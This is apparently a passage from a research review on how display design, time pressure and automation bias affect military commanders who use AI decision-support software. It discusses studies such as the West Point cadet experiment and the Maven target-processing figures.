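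Some of the Patriot result may also reflect sensible reasoning. In air defence, reports often arrive in the order that events happen, and an aircraft that leaves a safe corridor may well be more dangerous than one that enters it. Adelman and Bresnick treated the difference as a bias, but it is clearly a bias only if the officers could tell that only the order of presentation had changed. A better test for command software would give the time of the event in every report and change only the order in which the screen shows the reports.

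Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, reduced the air-defence task to two facts, an aircraft's route and its identity. Participants saw these in either order, then judged whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. In some experiments of this kind, recency (giving more weight to the latest information) faded as participants learned from repeated trials how reliable each cue was. In others, it persisted despite similar practice. Commanders rarely get hundreds of quick trials with immediate feedback, so even if practice can reduce recency in an experiment, it may not do so in a headquarters.

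Recency, the tendency to give later evidence more weight when evidence conflicts, has the broadest support of any presentation effect, since different researchers have found it in laboratory participants and in doctors. The evidence from serving officers is narrower. Adelman took part in both pieces of Patriot research, so they corroborate each other less than work by two independent teams would. Both also tested crews identifying single aircraft, whereas a brigade commander choosing between two bridges has more kinds of evidence to consider and usually more people to debate the choice with.

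### Wording and the choice of options

In the usual test of framing, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average result. Suppose 300 of the brigade's soldiers are cut off on the far bank. Plan A will save 100 of them. Plan B has a one in three chance of saving all 300 and a two in three chance of saving none. The staff could also describe the same plans by their losses. Under Plan A, 200 soldiers die. Under Plan B, there is a one in three chance that nobody dies and a two in three chance that all 300 do. People tend to prefer the certain plan when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

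One explanation, from fuzzy-trace theory, is that people reduce the numbers to a simple contrast before they choose. In the first wording, Plan A saves some soldiers and Plan B may save none. In the second, some soldiers die under Plan A and perhaps none die under Plan B. The first contrast favours Plan A and the second favours Plan B, although the numbers are identical.

The wording of a choice can sway experienced national security professionals as well as inexperienced students. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making* describes a study led by the psychologist Valerie Reyna. Intelligence agents in the study were more willing than college students to take risks with human lives when the outcomes were worded as losses, and they were more confident in their choices. The study tested intelligence agents rather than military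 commanders, and they were choosing between written scenarios, though Reyna argues that framing effects do predict real behaviour.

Command software frames outcomes through its column labels. A planning tool can describe the same plans by their losses, under "expected casualties", or by what survives, under "force remaining". *Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Time Stress*, an Army Research Institute study, also considers how people judge an outcome by where it falls relative to a goal. A line on a chart at "80% of vehicles ready" could make 78% look like a failure and 82% look like a success.

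The set of options on a screen can also affect a choice. In *Elicitation of Cognitive Biases in Military Decision-Making Contexts*, Livingston, Decker and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory tested whether graphs would protect people from three known biases of this kind. One question described a sandstorm about to hit two bases, with protective covers for only one base's tanks. Splitting the covers evenly would probably leave five tanks disabled at each base. A second plan would leave seven disabled at one base and three at the other. A third would save every tank at one base but leave twelve disabled at the other. That is two more in total than under either alternative, but the third plan is attractive because it reduces one base's losses to zero.

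Another question added a decoy to a choice between a fast computer network with a higher security risk and a slow one with a lower risk. The decoy was a third network that was both slower and riskier than the fast one. Nobody has a reason to pick it, but its presence can make the fast network look more attractive. The last bias was a preference for the middle option.

Graphs made no detectable difference to any of the three effects. In the decoy questions, participants who liked the graphs chose the option the decoy was meant to favor more often than those who disliked them (73.5% against 61.1%). According to the presentation's summary, fewer than half of choices indicated a bias, which is hard to reconcile with those rates. The null result is useful because charts are often suggested as a way to improve decisions. It is also relevant to software that recommends courses of action. When a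 tool offers a commander three plans, the selection determines what each plan is compared with, and a weak third plan might make one of the other two more attractive.

How people give their answers may also matter. Anchoring usually means that an irrelevant number pulls a later estimate towards it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports that the effect disappeared in two studies that let participants answer on a visual scale or choose between two alternatives, instead of using the classic method. If that holds for military tasks, an officer who has to type a figure for enemy strength might be easier to sway than one who marks a range on a scale. But these were general psychological studies, and two of them are not enough to justify redesigning a targeting screen.

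### Showing uncertainty

A map symbol usually doesn't show the software's confidence score for what it has identified. A "tank company" with a score of 0.55 can look exactly like one with a score of 0.99, and a commander who sees both may treat them as equally real. The display could print the score beside the symbol or make the symbol itself look uncertain, for example by blurring it.

Richard Finger and Ann Bisantz compared three ways of showing uncertainty in *Utilizing Graphical Formats to Convey Uncertainty in a Decision-Making Task* (2002). Participants had to identify potential targets as hostile or friendly. Some saw icons that became less distinct as the identification became less certain, some saw ordinary icons with numerical probabilities, and some saw both. Those who saw only the degraded icons did as well as the others on some measures and better on the rest. People could apparently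 judge uncertainty from an icon alone, which matters on a crowded map with no room for numbers.

Showing uncertainty helps only to the extent that the software estimates its own uncertainty correctly. If a model trained on desert images gives a row of farm vehicles a score of 0.95 for being tanks, the display will show a sharply drawn tank company. Blurring also leaves out any uncertainty that the model does not measure, such as the chance that nobody has searched the southern road. Because a probability has to be put into words, its framing can also affect the decision. An officer may be slower to fire at something labelled "40% likely to be harmless" than at something labelled "60% likely to be hostile".

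### Highlighting and gaze-based cues

Highlighting makes some items on a screen easier to notice without removing the others. In *Target Cueing in Visual Search* (1999), Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and F. Jacob Seagull had participants search simulated terrain for military targets while a display marked where some of them were. The cues helped people find the targets they expected, but drew attention away from unexpected targets that had no cue, even though these were in plain view.

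In the river example, a yellow box around the tanks on the north road would help the staff see them, but it might also make the staff less likely to notice a bridging vehicle a few centimetres away on the screen. That would be a strong case of the structure claim, because an officer would miss a displayed fact even though the software had removed nothing.

How highlighting affects judgment depends partly on what the software marks. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) summarises a 2022 experiment by Frame and colleagues that compared two aids for reading military intelligence scenes. One aid marked every person and vehicle, while the other marked only the most relevant elements, including less obvious ones such as weapons and gas canisters. People identified the essential elements better with the selective aid. This result favours selective software, provided that somebody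 knows in advance what is relevant. The experimenters knew because they chose the scenes, but a model may not identify the relevant elements correctly when the enemy is new.

Jei and colleagues tested a way to guide attention without constantly marking everything. They put 25 volunteers, with an average age of 22 and mostly students with military training, in a simulated command centre with several large displays. Each volunteer acted as mission commander for a political convoy crossing hostile territory while three drones searched ahead for missiles. The commander could hold the convoy, change its route, move drones or call for help from a surveillance aircraft. Twice in each trial, the experimenters pulled the commander away to do another task, as happens in real headquarters.

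An eye tracker followed where the commander looked on the main map. If something important happened, such as the loss of a drone, and the commander did not look at the relevant place within three seconds, the software showed a warning message, changed a colour or made a box blink. If the commander had already looked, the software did nothing, to avoid distracting someone who had seen the event.

Every volunteer did one trial with the cues and one without. The researchers scored each trial out of 100, with up to 50 points for the convoy's remaining health, 35 for completion time and 15 for reporting late air strikes. Overall, scores were significantly better with the cues (p = 0.013, meaning a difference this large would be unlikely if the cues had no effect). But only the volunteers who did the trial without cues first scored clearly better with them (p < 0.001). Those who started with the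 cues scored about the same in both trials (p = 0.770).

Practice could explain the second result even if the cues helped. Suppose the cues add ten points and practice on the first trial adds another ten. Volunteers who start without cues get both benefits in their second trial and improve by twenty points. Those who start with cues have the cues in the first trial and the practice in the second, so their scores stay level. The researchers found this pattern. Jei and colleagues raise another possibility, that people benefit from the cues only after they have learned the task. They recommend a new experiment with separate groups, because complete data from 23 people cannot settle which explanation is right.

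The cues did not clearly speed up decisions. After an interruption, the median time to a first decision in complex situations was 7 seconds with the cues and 11 seconds without them. In simple situations, it was 5 seconds with the cues and 4 seconds without them. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The eye-tracking results are weaker than the performance result. With the cues, volunteers spent less time looking at the convoy's health bar, a median total of about 13 seconds instead of 19. Jei and colleagues suggest that the volunteers checked it less because the convoy was taking less damage. But only two of the 16 comparisons of this kind reached significance, and about one would be expected to do so by chance.

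In interviews, 88% of the volunteers said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues see this as an advantage, since some earlier experiments found that conspicuous alerts annoyed people. It also means that software can influence a commander's performance without the commander knowing, which is a risk if the software is wrong. The software in this simulation was never wrong about which events were important, because the researchers had chosen them. The study also had no group that received the same cues regardless of where people looked, so cues that didn't rely on eye tracking might have worked as well.

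Even with these limits, the study is evidence that a display can influence decisions for the better. The volunteers had the main facts on their screens in both trials, but they protected the convoy better when the software pointed out what they had missed.

### Removing clutter

Software can also guide attention by making less important items harder to see. Mark St. John, Harvey Smallman and colleagues tested this in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (2005) with 27 experienced US Navy users. In a simulated air-defence task, the users watched a crowded airspace and responded to threatening aircraft. An algorithm continually rated each aircraft's threat level and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones.

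Users responded to threats 25% faster when an algorithm dimmed some of the aircraft on their display, and 25 of the 27 users preferred the dimming. It helped most with threats near the edges of the display. It had very little effect on which aircraft users judged to be serious threats, because they did not fully trust the algorithm and checked some of the dimmed aircraft themselves.

This result is mixed evidence for the structure claim. The display changed how quickly experienced people acted but barely changed their assessment of the facts. One likely reason is that dimmed symbols stay on the map, where an officer who has doubts can still look at them. The same algorithm would give less protection if it deleted the symbols instead of dimming them.

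A more recent test suggests that the benefit of filtering a display depends on how busy people are. In *Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces*, a master's thesis written with the Swedish defence company Saab, Hallenberg and Palmgren (2025) compared radar displays with and without a filter that adapts to the situation. Under a high workload, people performed better with the filter, understood the situation better and felt more in control. When the workload was low, the filter made little difference to performance or understanding, and people felt more in control without it.

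Hallenberg and Palmgren decided by hand what the filter in this test should do, instead of using real AI. The result therefore shows how people might work with a filter that makes sensible choices, and a trained model might make worse ones. Feeling in control is also a poor guide to whether anyone could catch a mistake. A busy operator may feel in control because the screen has become manageable, even if the filter has removed the one track that mattered.

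## What time pressure changes

Under a deadline, ranking can have the same effect as filtering, because reports low on the list may go unread. In the earlier example, the middle threshold leaves 93 reports on the river brigade's list, 45 of them important. At thirty seconds each, an officer with an hour can read them all, whatever their order. An officer with twenty minutes can read only the first 40, which leaves 53 unread. About 19 of those 40 will be important if the list is in random order, and all 40 will be if the ranking is perfect.

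### How people search when time is short

*Effects of Time Pressure*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, summarises older research on how people cope with deadlines. People work faster, concentrate on what seems most important and skip some of the rest. As the deadline gets tighter, they become less likely to rely on speed alone. They may stick to one familiar method, even a poor one. An officer who read twice as fast could get through 80 of the 93 reports, but might miss a remark about a cracked pier in the middle of one. An officer who kept to thirty seconds per report would have to skip 53, and the easiest to skip are those at the bottom of the list.

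*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) reports an experiment on hurried search in airport security. The researchers asked 45 novices to look for a gun or knife in X-ray images of bags, giving one group five seconds per bag and the other ten. Each person glimpsed the whole image, then uncovered it piece by piece by moving a small window with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it the person searched.

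The five-second group got 83.7% of the bags right, compared with 90.4% for the ten-second group. Most of the extra errors were missed weapons. When a bag contained no weapon, the five-second group stopped searching after uncovering less of it. Some of the extra misses may instead have occurred because running out of time counted as answering "no weapon". A headquarters can have a similar default, in which a plan goes ahead unless somebody objects before the deadline.

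The experiment also tested what happens when people learn where to look. In each half of the session, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With ten seconds to search, people found weapons equally well in that quarter and elsewhere. With five seconds, they were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in the usual quarter. Officers similarly learn to expect important items at the top of a ranked list. If they search the list in the same way, a deadline will reduce their chances of noticing an important report most when the software has ranked it too low.

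People in both groups stopped searching sooner when a bag contained a weapon. Stopping early makes sense when screening luggage, because one gun is enough reason to open a bag. It is riskier for a commander, who may read a report of tanks on the north road and stop before reaching a report about the south.

### Recognising a familiar situation

Experienced commanders often don't compare several options carefully, though doing so might make hurried searching matter less. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues concluded this in the 1980s after interviewing fire commanders about difficult incidents. Their recognition-primed decision model describes what the commanders seemed to do instead.

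1. The commander matches the situation to a familiar type. The match suggests which signs matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what action usually works.
2. The commander checks whether events fit those expectations. If they don't, the commander looks for more information or another explanation.
3. The commander imagines carrying out the usual action and gives the order if it seems to work. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it or considers another action.

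Because the commander considers actions one at a time, the first workable one wins, even if a later one would have been better.

Suppose the brigade's screen opens with "tank company, north road". The commander recognises an attempt to cross in the north, expects artillery and bridging vehicles to follow, and considers sending the reserve battalion to the northern bridge. The commander imagines it arriving in time and gives the order. If the screen had listed the same reports but opened with the one about enemy engineers measuring the southern bank, the commander might have recognised the northern tanks as a feint and held the reserve back.

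A commander's first picture of the situation influences what they look for next and which action comes to mind. Time pressure gives that picture even more weight because it leaves less time to check whether events fit it.

Klein's best-known case shows the value of that check. A fire lieutenant and his crew sprayed water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire, but it did not die down, and the living room was hotter and quieter than he expected. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant could feel the heat, but a commander who depends on a screen can notice only what it shows. If the screen shows no bridging vehicles in the north, the enemy may have none there, or the software may have scored them below the threshold.

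Klein built his model from interviews about fires, so applying it to ranked displays is an inference. Relying on recognition also often works well. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for studying biased judgment, agreed in 2009 that expert intuition deserves trust where situations follow regular patterns and the expert has learned them from feedback. Fire commanders see many kitchen fires, but few brigade commanders have defended many river crossings. An enemy can also deliberately imitate a familiar pattern.

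### Whether deadlines increase reliance on software

Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence is that people rely more on software when they have less time. *Offloading Score* (2026), a study of people doing coding tasks with AI tools, calls the evidence "robust". Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), consider it mixed. They cite *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), by Stephen Rice's research group, for greater reliance and Rieger and Manzey's *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2020) for reduced reliance.

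Rice's group had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with help from software. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) reports that people with less time depended on the software more, which improved their results when the software was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes related work by Rice and Keller, in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. People under time pressure tended to follow the aid and did at least as well as it did alone.

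Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray in a simulated luggage screening task. When the software gave its advice before people inspected the bag, the shorter limit reduced performance with or without the software. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit reduced performance only for people working without the software. Time pressure never improved overall performance. Rieger and Manzey don't mention a fall in reliance in their abstract, so the two groups disagree less than you would think from the citations. They disagree more clearly about whether a deadline can help people by making them follow good advice.

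The difference in tasks may explain this. In the luggage experiment with the mouse, which also included a software aid, Rieger and colleagues again found no sign that people depended on it more under time pressure. They suggest that Rice's much harsher deadlines may have forced people to depend on the software. Their task was also fairly easy, and their software was right only 85% of the time. People got 88.3% of the bags right alone and 86.3% with the software, so they had good reason not to defer to it. The milder deadline might also explain Rieger and Manzey's results, but low reliability cannot fully explain them, because one of their aids was highly reliable. An analyst with no time to study a drone image can only follow the software or guess, while one with a few more seconds can still look, though less thoroughly.

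Boussemart and colleagues studied a task closer to a commander's work. Sixteen people, mostly MIT students, assigned missiles to missions using software that could propose a plan on request. These plans followed the fixed rules but were usually not the best available. In one run, participants had five minutes. In the other, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving ninety seconds to replan.

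The odds that people used the software were about twice as high in the run with new orders. But the new orders also meant making a second plan, so people may have used it more partly because they had more work. Several people said afterwards that they should have used the software when the orders changed, but had felt too much time pressure to think clearly.

Under time pressure, people can also follow software more often without becoming more deferential to it. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants said whether each pair showed the same person, saw the answer from a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, then answered again. They changed their answer on 17.7% of trials after a two-second view and on 14.8% after a ten-second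 view. The researchers note that participants also gave more wrong first answers after a short view, so they had more disagreements with the software to resolve.

Hua and colleagues found no significant increase in how often people accepted the system's mistakes when hurried. But the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, too few to rule out an increase. In an earlier experiment with an easier set of faces, the results followed the predicted pattern but were not statistically significant.

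Explaining the software's advice does not necessarily remove the effect of a deadline. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Participants used the advice more accurately when the software showed more about its reasoning, but they were still less accurate with a 12-second limit than with a 25-second one. A hurried officer also needs time to read and judge the explanation.

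### The pathology experiment

Rosbach and colleagues measured separately how often experts accept bad advice and how large the resulting errors are. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimates on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

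The researchers counted a judgment as automation bias when an expert first placed an image on the correct side of a 25% cut-off used in genetic testing, then moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 judgments (7%) without the countdown and the same number with it. The average error in those cases was 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it, but there were too few cases to test the difference statistically. If the difference is real, the unchanged 7% understates the effect of time pressure, because the mistakes were larger on average.

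The study also measured how strongly the experts anchored on the AI's figure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). At those averages, an expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would settle on 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it. A separate analysis treated the final answer as a weighted mix of the expert's own estimate and the AI's. Under the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

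Even so, the AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The experiment had no group that made both sets of estimates without AI, so ordinary inconsistency may account for some of the 38 reversals.

### The arithmetic of review

These experiments gave people seconds for each item. A headquarters can reach similar limits if the number of items grows faster than the number of reviewers. If each reviewing post has one person on duty around the clock and every item gets one review, the average time available per item is 1,440 minutes times the number of posts, divided by the number of items per day.

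| Items in 24 hours | Time per item with one post | Time per item with ten posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.44 minutes | 14.4 minutes |
| 5,000 | about 17 seconds | about 2.9 minutes |

This is only an illustration. The US military's staffing for such reviews is not public, and staffs prepare many targets well before an operation, when they have more time. The averages also assume that work arrives evenly. If half of the 5,000 items arrived within four hours, ten posts would have less than one minute per item.

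According to GZERO Media, Katrina Manson reported that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. She also warned that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. The processing figures don't show how many strikes took place or how many targets reached a person. If software rejected 4,000 of the 5,000 before anyone saw them, reviewers would have as much time for each remaining target as before, but nobody would have checked the rejections.

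Whether 2.9 minutes is too short depends on the task. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that a time limit doesn't always create pressure, and describes models that compare the time available with the time a task requires. A reviewer could probably decide in 2.9 minutes whether a yellow box contains a truck, but finding out who is inside a building might take an hour. A headquarters would need more than 200 posts to spend an hour on each of 5,000 targets in one day.

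### Whether saved time goes to judgment

By collecting the reports and drafting the target file, software can also give officers more time to decide. Suppose a team has 600 minutes, and each target takes 50 minutes to research and 10 to judge, so the team finishes ten. If software cuts the research to five minutes per target, the team can spend 55 minutes judging each one and still finish ten.

| Targets handled in 600 minutes | Research time for each | Time left to judge each |
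|---|---|---|
| 10, without the software | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 10, with the software | 5 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 40, with the software | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 100, with the software | 5 minutes | 1 minute |

The team could handle four times as many targets and still judge each one as carefully as before. At 100 targets, it would have a tenth of the original time for each judgment, even if the software worked perfectly. Whoever sets the number of targets therefore strongly influences how the team uses the saved time. The Israeli officer B. described constant pressure to supply more targets, and such pressure could absorb any time the software saved.

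How long a commander can take to decide also depends on who sets the deadline. A commander choosing when to attack can often wait for another check. The river commander cannot delay the enemy's tanks, so software that sorts the reports ten minutes sooner gives the brigade ten more minutes to decide.

Those minutes help most after the software has given its answer. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medicine, cites studies in which people with enough time after seeing AI advice followed it less blindly. But extra time may help little if people use it to redo a task that the software does better. In the face-matching experiment, people who had ten seconds to look and the system's help were right 79.8% of the time, while the system alone was right 92.3% of the time.

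In the hurried run of the missile experiment, the participant with the best result accepted the computer's plan, then reassigned two missiles. One person's success proves little, but a commander could divide the work in the same way. At the river, the commander would accept the software's count of the tanks and use the ten minutes to ask the engineers whether the northern bridge can carry a tank.

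## What people do when the machine's advice is right or wrong

A commander who accepts the software's tank count but asks the engineers about the bridge is choosing which outputs to trust. The commander could err by accepting a bad count (automation bias) or rejecting a good one (algorithm aversion). To measure both mistakes, researchers ask people a question with a known answer, give them advice that is sometimes wrong, and record who changes their answer.

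### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They had invited 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, offering a small bonus in course marks for finishing. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from a 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). To match the cadets, they kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

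Both groups looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five untimed practice pictures with feedback, they identified ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds each. In the five easier pictures, they could work out the answer from what they saw. In the five harder ones, one feature was completely hidden, so they could not always be sure.

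Participants gave a first answer, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation from a "team member". The screen described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep their first answer or change it. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

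The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check that advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516), compared with 9.0% (143 of 1,592) for the public, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001).

Kahn and colleagues also give a second pair of figures, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. They are higher mainly because they leave out the trials with correct advice, which the first pair includes even though nobody could follow wrong advice in them. The second pair comes from a statistical model of the 870 trials with wrong advice across both groups. The model adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI.

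| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| Switches as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Adjusted estimate for trials with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 4.4% to 12.1% | 15.0% to 21.3% |

The model's adjustments seem to make little difference, since a rough calculation without them gives almost the same result. If half of the advice was wrong, cadets received wrong advice about 258 times and followed it 20 times (7.8%), while the public received it about 796 times and followed it 143 times (18.0%).

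Even the higher figures probably understate how often wrong advice changes a correct answer, because they include trials in which the first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed with it. This probably happened more often to the public than to the cadets. The public got only 52% of the practice pictures right, when guessing would have scored about 50%, and the cadets got 77% right.

This difference in skill could explain part of the result. A person who is guessing loses little by taking a second opinion, while a cadet who can recognise the aircraft has good reason to ignore bad advice. The gap remained after controlling for practice scores, which counts against this explanation, although those scores came from only five pictures and so measure skill only roughly.

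### Whether cadets rejected correct advice

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and members of the public did so in 45.1%. They conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias and equally common in both groups. However, both percentages appear to include people who agreed with the AI from the start.

The problem is that the study counts someone as following advice only if they switch their answer to match it. Suppose the aircraft is friendly. A cadet's answers would then seem to fall into these categories:

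| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | How the study appears to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Enemy | Enemy | Automation bias |
| Enemy | Friendly | Friendly | Correct use |
| Enemy | Friendly | Enemy | Algorithm aversion |
| Friendly | Friendly | Friendly | Algorithm aversion |

The cadet in the last row was right, heard that the AI agreed, and sensibly kept the same answer. This does not suggest aversion to algorithms.

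The totals support this reading. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 519 of the easier rounds should have included it. The reported total is 516, so it must cover nearly all of these, including those where the AI and the cadet agreed. If the AI was right in half of them, the study counts 229 of about 258 correct recommendations as rejected, or nearly nine in ten. Cadets who identified most of the practice aircraft correctly are unlikely to have disagreed with correct advice that often.

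The true rejection rate depends on how many first answers were correct, which the paper does not report for these rounds. If cadets were right 77% of the time, as during practice, they already agreed with about 199 of the 258 correct recommendations. They then refused the correct advice in about 30 of the remaining 59 cases, or roughly half. If the public was right 52% of the time, the same calculation gives about 304 refusals in 382 disagreements, or 80%.

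These calculations are illustrations, because the practice pictures were untimed and people probably did worse under a deadline. But they show that the groups could differ greatly even though their published rates were nearly identical. Part of the original finding may still hold, because on the same assumptions cadets gave up a correct answer in only about 10% of the trials where the AI wrongly contradicted them. They would still have refused good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. Kahn and colleagues note that people may refuse good advice because they are confident in their own answer, without distrusting the AI.

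### What people hear about testing

Cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the screen said that it had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. The matched public hardly distinguished between the two, changing their answers in 11.7% and 11.4% of trials. (The paper's text gives overall switching rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, while its tables give 14% and 23% without explaining the difference. In both versions, cadets switch less.)

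Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust is well calibrated, meaning that it matches the system's reliability. Outside the laboratory, a well-tested system should be right more often. In the experiment, though, the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so cadets could not use the description to judge whether the advice was right. The result shows that cadets respond to a claim about testing, but not that they can tell whether the claim is true.

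A brigade's software could come with a similar claim, which might be true only in the desert where engineers tested it. Officers would need to know where the tests took place and how often the software was wrong.

Cadets also switched about as often with AI advice (6.5% of trials) as with advice from a human analyst (6.1%). Their mistakes with AI may therefore reflect how they take advice in general, and the same wrong answer from a staff officer might have misled them about as often.

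### How far the result applies to commanders

Cadets are not commanders, and most have never had to answer for a decision in combat. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022, so the cadets had three more years of exposure to AI tools. The matching also left other differences between the groups. Women made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the public sample, which came from nine countries.

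These differences make it hard to say why cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain it, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. Cadets scored higher on the study's index of AI background (0.41 on average, against 0.25). But in the statistical model, people with more AI background were not detectably less likely to follow wrong advice. Something else about West Point, such as the kind of student it admits, may matter more.

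The experiment also could not measure omission errors. When participants received no advice, they had no chance to revise their answer, so the researchers could not see whether the lack of AI advice affected them.

The study tests a single recommendation about a single aircraft, not a filtered or ranked picture. Every participant saw the aircraft before hearing from the AI and could compare its recommendation with what they had seen. An officer looking at a filtered map may never see the report that the software got wrong, and so has no first answer to defend. Wood and colleagues' caution about applying criticisms of one type of system to another also applies to reassuring results.

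### The nine-country study

In the larger survey, published in a journal in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn studied how people's background in AI affects their response to its advice. They gave each of the roughly 9,000 respondents a score based on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. They then estimated how often people at each level would change their answer after receiving the AI's advice.

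The estimate is 20% for people with the least background, rises to 25% for those with a moderate amount, and falls to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On their account, newcomers distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and experts know when to check it.

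However, switching is a poor measure of trusting too much, because someone who corrects a mistake on the AI's advice counts towards the curve as much as someone who abandons a correct answer. A figure in the study's appendix separates the two. Among people with low practice scores, about 50% of the changes the AI prompted were improvements for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with a lot. This is better evidence that background helps people judge advice, although only for this part of the sample.

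The high end of the curve is also based on few people. About three-quarters of respondents scored below 0.32 on a 0-to-1 index, and only 25 of the 9,016 fully answered both knowledge questions. Officers who use a targeting system every day might score well outside the range where the survey has much data.

The curve may help explain why the West Point model showed no effect of AI background. That model was designed to detect a steady rise or fall, so it would tend to miss an effect that rises and then falls. But background may also matter less than the curve suggests.

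Confidence in one's own ability had a clearer effect. People who got none of the practice pictures right changed more than 25% of their answers after AI advice, while those who got all five right changed 18%. This difference is sensible if people know how good they are at the task, and the practice rounds had just shown them. Commanders rarely get such direct feedback on their judgments.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for military personnel in this task because identifying aircraft is a fairly low-level job and they saw no reason to expect a difference. In the later West Point results, however, the matched members of the public made roughly twice as many errors of this kind as the military participants, so error rates from public surveys should not be used directly to estimate how soldiers will behave.

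### What senior officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers closer to high command. In October 2023, Lushenko asked students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55, to imagine the US Army using a new AI technology in a large war. Each officer read nine versions of the scenario and rated their trust after each one, from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust"). The versions varied nine features at random, including the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control, the number of civilian casualties and the rules governing its use.

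Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust averaged 0.68 for AI that collected intelligence and 0.66 for AI that protected forces, both higher than for AI that carried out strikes. Officers also trusted AI more if humans kept some control of it and if international rules governed it.

The gap between 0.70 and 0.59 is less than half a point on the original five-point scale, so precision changed the officers' opinions only moderately. All of these averages are also above the midpoint, which does not fit well with the claim in an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), that service members overall question the merits of working with machines in such a war.

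What officers say about trust may not match what they do. None of the surveyed officers received a recommendation from an AI, so the survey cannot show whether they would have spotted a wrong one. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenario describes technology that army forces use on the battlefield. An officer who trusts a precise drone might still question software that recommends when to end a campaign.

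Both the officers and the cadets gave AI more credit when it was described as more precise or better tested. A procurement office or a contractor usually supplies that description, and a busy headquarters has little chance to check it.

### When people rely on their own eyes

Soldiers can also ignore software almost completely. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes experiments in 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission and watched twelve video clips of about 20 seconds each. In each clip, a stranger appeared and the trainee decided whether to shoot. The rules allowed shooting only after positive identification of hostile intent.

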